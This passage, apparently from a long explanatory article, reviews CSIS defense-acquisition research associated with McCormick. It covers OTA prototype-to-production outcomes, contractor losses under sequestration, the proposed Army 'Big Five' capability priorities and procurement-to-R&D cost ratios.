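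According to the Congressional Research Service, DoD's inspector general examined 209 prototype agreements from FY 1994 to FY 2001 and found that traditional contractors had received 95 percent of the $5.7 billion awarded. That finding predates the current rules, so it can't be used to estimate today's share.

### Would prototypes reach production?

CSIS's *Defense Acquisition Trends 2020* ended with three questions about the effects of the shift to OTAs. The first was whether prototypes could go directly into production or would first need something like stage 6.5 to make them easier to manufacture, maintain and use in the field. The brief warned that officials in a hurry might skip that phase and face higher production and maintenance costs later.

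The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 18 weapons projects that had used prototype other transaction agreements (OTAs). Ten had moved, or planned to move, to ordinary contracts for more development and testing before production. Only two planned to use the special rule that allows production to follow a prototype OTA without another competition. Two satellite projects planned to put the prototypes into service and replace them with newer ones after about five years.

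The remaining four had no settled plan. One was a long-range howitzer that the Army canceled because its gun could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributed that failure to immature technology, not to the OTA. The sample came almost entirely from the Army and the space agencies, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

DoD doesn't have a reliable count for the whole department. For FY 2023 it listed 48 ordinary production contracts that had followed from prototype OTAs, but GAO found that only seven really were such contracts. Spending on production OTAs is easier to measure:

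| Fiscal year | Prototype OTAs | Production OTAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $16.8 billion |
| 2022 | $10.7 billion | $1.1 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 2023 | $14.0 billion | $2.2 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 2024 | $16.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $18.2 billion |

These totals, calculated from GAO's figures, are adjusted for inflation, and the FY 2021 total includes $3.4 billion for COVID-19. They support McCormick's forecast, quoted by ExecutiveGov, that OTA use would keep rising, but more slowly than in the previous few years. They also show that production remained a small part of OTA spending. Many of the largest production OTAs were for software, computer systems or commercial products adapted for military use.

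Software is also where DoD has pushed hardest for OTAs. On March 6, 2025, the secretary of defense told the department to use them by default for programs on its software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures for delivering software quickly and in stages. An executive order in April favored them for defense purchases more broadly. Software needs no factory, so it moves from prototype to production much more easily than a missile does, and success with it would be little evidence of whether OTAs can deliver complex hardware.

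The memo had no obvious early effect on spending. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), a market analysis, found that defense OTA spending on information technology had held steady. GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)*, another commercial count, put OTAs across the government at $18.3 billion in FY 2025, slightly less than the year before. Neither is an official total, and the memo came out more than five months into FY 2025.

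### Could new suppliers manufacture at scale, and would the industry consolidate?

The CSIS brief also raised the question of whether nontraditional suppliers could run the large factories that complex weapons require. The question rested on the assumption that these suppliers were receiving "the bulk of the OTA work", but the participation label could not establish that they were. In most of the 18 projects that GAO studied, the lead company was a traditional contractor such as Raytheon or Lockheed Martin, and nontraditional suppliers provided parts or expertise. Only two projects had nontraditional lead contractors.

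The evidence on this question is therefore limited. Five of the 18 projects had kept their nontraditional suppliers for production or planned to, and seven had not decided. Officials reported difficulties mostly with accounting rather than manufacturing. Suppliers on two Army projects struggled to meet the cost rules of ordinary contracts, and helping them comply added two to three months to one project.

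Microsoft's headset program shows that size alone doesn't solve the problem. Technical faults delayed the program, and the Army reduced its scale. By April 2025 the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion, a small fraction of the original maximum, and planned a new competition for the next version.

The brief's final question was whether the industry would consolidate substantially within five to ten years, or by roughly 2025 to 2030. In this scenario, traditional companies would lose revenue as new suppliers' prototypes became the next generation of weapons, and would respond by buying or partnering with those suppliers.

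GAO found one clear example, in which a lead contractor bought a nontraditional supplier that was having trouble with the government's cost rules. But the traditional companies' share of OTA money was not falling. Excluding anything they received through consortia, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon received about 6 percent of OTA money from FY 2015 to FY 2020, or about 7 percent without the COVID-19 agreement, and 11 percent from FY 2021 to FY 2024. The pressure expected to drive consolidation had not appeared in the OTA data by FY 2024, although many of the prototypes had yet to reach production.

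## Studies of budget cuts, Army modernization and weapons development

Alongside the annual reports, McCormick worked with Hunter on three narrower questions: which companies lost work when the defense budget fell, what the Army should buy with less money, and whether new weapons now needed more research per dollar of production. Sanders co-authored the work on the first and third.

### Who lost work when the budget fell

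The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped defense spending for each year from FY 2012 to FY 2021. It also required a congressional committee to find further savings, with automatic cuts, known as sequestration, to follow if it failed. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. Congress then raised the caps year after year, but they stayed well below what DoD had planned to spend. War funding was exempt from the caps but also fell steeply.

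In July 2013 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned of "a decade-long modernization holiday" and asked what the budget cuts would do to private industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industrial Base on the Edge*. Many commentators thought small firms would suffer most because they had fewer contracts to fall back on. In *Measuring the Impact of Sequestration and the Drawdown*, McCormick, Hunter and Sanders (2017) objected that this debate rested largely on anecdotes, and they used contract records to test the claims.

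They sorted the records by platform portfolio and compared yearly averages for three periods. Averaging reduced distortions from contract timing, such as when slow negotiations over an F-35 contract pushed a large sum into the next fiscal year.

| Yearly average | FY 2009–2010 | FY 2011–2012 | FY 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract obligations | about $410 billion | $389 billion | about $300 billion |
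| Companies with prime contracts | 78,500 | 72,600 | 61,700 |
| Small firms' share of the money | 16 percent | 16 percent | 18 percent |
| Share awarded without competition | 39 percent | 41 percent | 43 percent |
| Share competed but with one offer | 11 percent | 9 percent | 7 percent |

The best-known finding was the loss of about 17,000 prime contractors, or roughly a fifth. The loss is measured from the average for FY 2009 and FY 2010, although Defense News reported it as a decline between 2011 and 2015. The study counted companies in each period and didn't follow individual firms, so the figure is net, and more than 17,000 may have left while others arrived.

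Small firms, at least as a group, did better than commentators had predicted. Their number and their combined contracts both fell by roughly a fifth, so the average remaining small firm had about as much defense work as before. The five largest companies also kept their share of the total, but their R&D contracts fell 48 percent between the second and third periods, compared with 14 percent for medium-sized firms and 18 percent for small ones. Wes Bush, then the head of Northrop Grumman, said smaller firms were still much more vulnerable to swings in defense spending, according to Federal News Network's *DoD’s vendor base shrunk by 20 percent as defense cuts set in*.

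The number of companies and the level of competition did not always rise and fall together. Facilities and construction lost about 7,450 prime contractors between the second and third periods, equal to more than two-thirds of DoD's overall loss, although some of those firms also worked in other sectors. The overall loss is therefore a poor guide to how many makers of specialized weapons DoD lost. Despite the loss of contractors, the effectively competed share of construction spending rose from 70 to 76 percent over the whole study period, probably because builders have many civilian customers and can return to defense work. In space systems, the number of companies rose slightly while the competed share fell from 43 to 33 percent.

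Land vehicles had the worst losses. The sector lost almost a third of its prime contractors, according to Inside Defense's *With industrial base review underway, new report finds significant decline*. The study's figures imply that the sector's yearly contracts fell from about $30 billion to $16 billion and then to $7 billion. More than half of that fall came before sequestration. The Army had stopped buying large numbers of mine-resistant trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan, and it had canceled the Future Combat System. McCormick and colleagues acknowledged that the budget cuts were not the only cause. As in the annual reports, they could not separate the effects of the caps from those of the end of the wars, so they treated the two as a single "drawdown".

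### What the records could not show about subcontractors

Hunter, McCormick and Sanders originally planned a broader study. In their April 2017 slides, *Measuring the Impact of Sequestration and the Defense Drawdown*, they proposed to study both the sectors and the "tiers" of the industry, meaning the prime contractors and the layers of suppliers beneath them. For the lower tiers, they needed data from the Federal Subaward Reporting System, where prime contractors report their subcontracts.

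That database was missing most subcontract spending. A Pentagon office had estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the money paid to prime contractors often goes to subcontractors, but reported subcontracts came to about a fifth or a quarter of what prime contractors were paid. For Air Force aircraft, the proportion was 3 percent. A 2011 contract for a new tanker aircraft had no subcontracts on record. Contracts for a submarine and a version of the F-35 were each worth more than $10 billion but had about $100 million apiece in reported subcontracts.

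McCormick and colleagues decided that trends drawn from such data would probably mislead, so they limited the analysis to prime contractors. This was the right decision, but it meant they could not answer the main question of how many of the 17,000 had left defense work. A company that disappears from the prime records may have closed, found civilian customers, merged with a competitor or continued as a subcontractor. CSIS's summary page for Sanders, Hunter and McCormick's *Measuring the Impact of Sequestration and the Drawdown* still describes the study's purpose as measuring the effects "across all the tiers", which the finished study could not do.

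The Naval Postgraduate School paid for the research. Defense News reported that the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, co-produced it and released the summary in December 2017. The association's members stood to benefit from higher defense budgets, but the report's caution about the missing firms did not help their case.

### A new "Big Five" for the Army

The Army had taken a larger percentage cut in contracts than the other two military services, and it had chosen to protect training and readiness over new equipment. Earlier in 2017, McCormick and Hunter had proposed a solution in a long CSIS report, *The Army Modernization Imperative*, which they then condensed for Defense One.

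The original Big Five were weapons that the Army began buying in the 1970s and 1980s: the Abrams tank, the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, the Black Hawk and Apache helicopters, and the Patriot air defense missile. General Creighton Abrams had made them the Army's priorities after Vietnam. McCormick and Hunter wanted a similarly short list that everyone understood, but of capabilities instead of "platforms" (complete vehicles, aircraft or other systems).

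They argued first that modernization was underfunded. The Army's plans for FY 2017 put modernization spending about $7 billion a year below its historical average, with little relief in the following years. The Army also had almost nothing to buy. Hunter explained in Inside Defense's *After FCS collapse, Army contends with nearly empty vehicle pipeline* that research had continued during the spending cuts of the 1990s, so new technology was ready when the money returned, but this time R&D had collapsed too.

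The second part was that a new generation of combat vehicles would take more than a decade to reach soldiers, while Russia already had artillery with a longer range and a faster rate of fire, and was far ahead in electronic warfare. If the Army's whole strategy depended on one or two big programs, it would fail whenever they did, as had happened with the Future Combat System. McCormick and Hunter recommended upgrading existing equipment in regular, sizable steps, and allowed for some work on new vehicles, provided it didn't take over the budget.

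Their five priorities were:

- electronic warfare, which then received 0.8 percent of the Army's procurement budget
- air and missile defense, especially short-range defenses that could move with combat brigades
- cross-domain fires, meaning weapons that can hit targets on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace
- advanced protection, such as systems that destroy an incoming rocket before it hits a vehicle
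- logistics, including self-driving supply trucks and 3-D printed parts

They also asked for a fund not tied to any program so that the Army could respond to surprises. In the Defense One article, they called the delay a platform-first strategy would cause "simply unacceptable".

The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because all of the original Big Five were new platforms. Their success supports choosing a few priorities, but not avoiding new designs. A reviewer at ClearanceJobs praised the research but thought the recommendations were too general to disagree with, and asked how exactly the Army should improve the Paladin, its main self-propelled howitzer, to match Russian artillery. The complaint is fair for cross-domain fires but less so for air defense, where the report named particular programs to speed up.

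The Army later tried to give the Paladin a much longer gun. That project is the canceled howitzer in GAO's sample, so upgrading an old platform can evidently fail too.

General Dynamics, DRS Technologies and L-3 Technologies paid for the report, according to CSIS. General Dynamics builds the Abrams and the Stryker armored vehicle and would gain from a strategy of upgrading them, but nothing suggests that the sponsors shaped the conclusions.

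### What the Army chose

The Army soon set six priorities of its own, listed in AUSA's *Seizing the High Ground*, a paper from the Association of the United States Army:

1. long-range precision fires
2. a next-generation combat vehicle
3. future vertical lift, meaning new helicopters and similar aircraft
4. the Army network
5. air and missile defense
6. soldier lethality

Air and missile defense is on both lists, and long-range fires overlap with cross-domain fires. But the Army's second and third priorities are the kind of new platforms that McCormick and Hunter had advised against relying on. Electronic warfare, advanced protection and logistics are not separate priorities on the Army's list.

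The money arrived sooner than the two authors had expected. In its plans for FY 2020 to FY 2024, the Army gave the six priorities 31 percent of a projected $187.5 billion for procurement and R&D, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Modernization Strategy*. That share, about $58 billion, was $33.1 billion more than the Army had projected for them a year earlier.

The warning about time has proved more accurate. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists all of the original Big Five as still in service, including about 2,640 Abrams tanks, 4,500 Bradleys and 2,100 Black Hawks. An opinion article in The Hill blamed this on the Army's long-standing difficulty in fielding major new weapons. *The State of the US Army*, an Army War College article, names artillery, electronic warfare and short-range air defense as critical gaps, all of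 which were in the 2017 diagnosis. The Army's FY 2027 budget request does move away from two of the old platforms, though mostly toward drones. Fox News reported that the request would cut Apache procurement from about $362 million to $1.5 million and Black Hawk procurement from about $913 million to $39 million.

### Research and production costs

The third study examined whether changes in weapons had made the old pattern of spending obsolete. Since FY 1955, DoD had spent an average of $2.20 on procurement (buying finished equipment) for every dollar spent on R&D. The ratio normally rose when budgets grew and fell when they shrank. It dropped to a record low of 1.22 in FY 1998 and recovered only to about 2.2 in the large budgets of the 2000s, whereas earlier peaks had been above 3.

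One possible reason was software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Software performed 8 percent of the F-4 fighter's functions in 1960 and 80 percent of the F-22's in 2000. A lasting shift would matter to companies such as Boeing, which often lost money on development and early production and made it back on later production.

In *Is the Ratio of Investment Between R&D to Production* (2018), McCormick, Hunter and Sanders tested the idea on individual programs. They used DoD's official cost reports to Congress on its largest programs, and a RAND database for older ones. They left out ships, which DoD buys differently, and programs that involved only research or only production. A library catalog entry lists a 2020 book version of the study, again with McCormick as first author.

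For each program the authors divided the expected procurement cost by the expected R&D cost. A missile with $1 billion of R&D and $4 billion of production would have a ratio of 4. They had estimates from the start of development for 245 programs and from the start of production for 176, with 126 programs in both groups. The median ratios, grouped by the decade in which a program began, were:

| Decade | All programs, at start of development | All programs, at start of production | Army programs, at start of development |
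|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3.84 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| 1980s | 3.11 | 4.92 | 3.13 |
| 1990s | 2.83 | 4.92 | 4.09 |
| 2000s | 3.20 | 2.93 | 5.25 |
| 2010s | 2.22 | 3.76 | 5.64 |

The answer for DoD as a whole was a qualified yes, because the development estimates had fallen but the production estimates were less clear. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between kinds of system, the development ratio fell 27 percent over 23 years, though this result was not significant at the usual 95 percent level. The ratio fell for the Air Force, the Navy and aircraft programs. The evidence was inconclusive for missiles and electronics.

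The ratio for Army programs, by contrast, rose significantly, although the authors trusted only the direction of the change because the possible range was so wide, and the last decade included just seven programs. The study concluded that each service's choices still mattered a great deal, even during rapid technological change. Software alone does not easily explain the Army result, since Army weapons also use more of it. The study could not test that explanation directly because it had no measure of how much software each program contained.

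The study's main weakness is that its ratios of procurement to development cost come from plans. If DoD planned to spend $10 billion designing an aircraft and $40 billion buying 400 of them, but stopped after 100, the planned ratio would be 4 and the actual ratio closer to 1. McCormick and his colleagues found a smaller drop in the 126 programs that had estimates from both the start of development and the start of production, where the median ratio fell from 4.05 to 3.64. They proposed to look next at the latest cost estimates and at canceled programs, which would have been a better test of whether the economics of weapons had changed.

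### Unmanned systems

McCormick was also the third author of *Military and Homeland Considerations through 2025* (Brannen, Griffin and McCormick 2014), a CSIS report on unmanned systems, one of his listed research interests. The report, dated February 27, 2014, argued that the United States could lose its lead in drones and other unmanned systems because DoD was losing interest in their wider uses as the war in Afghanistan wound down, while other countries were investing quickly.

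It mainly recommended creating a Defense Unmanned Systems Office, led by a two-star officer and reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense. According to Nextgov's *Study* (2014), the office would "monitor and advise" on research and testing budgets across the department. This advice would have made duplication between the services easier to see, but the services could have ignored it unless the deputy secretary acted.
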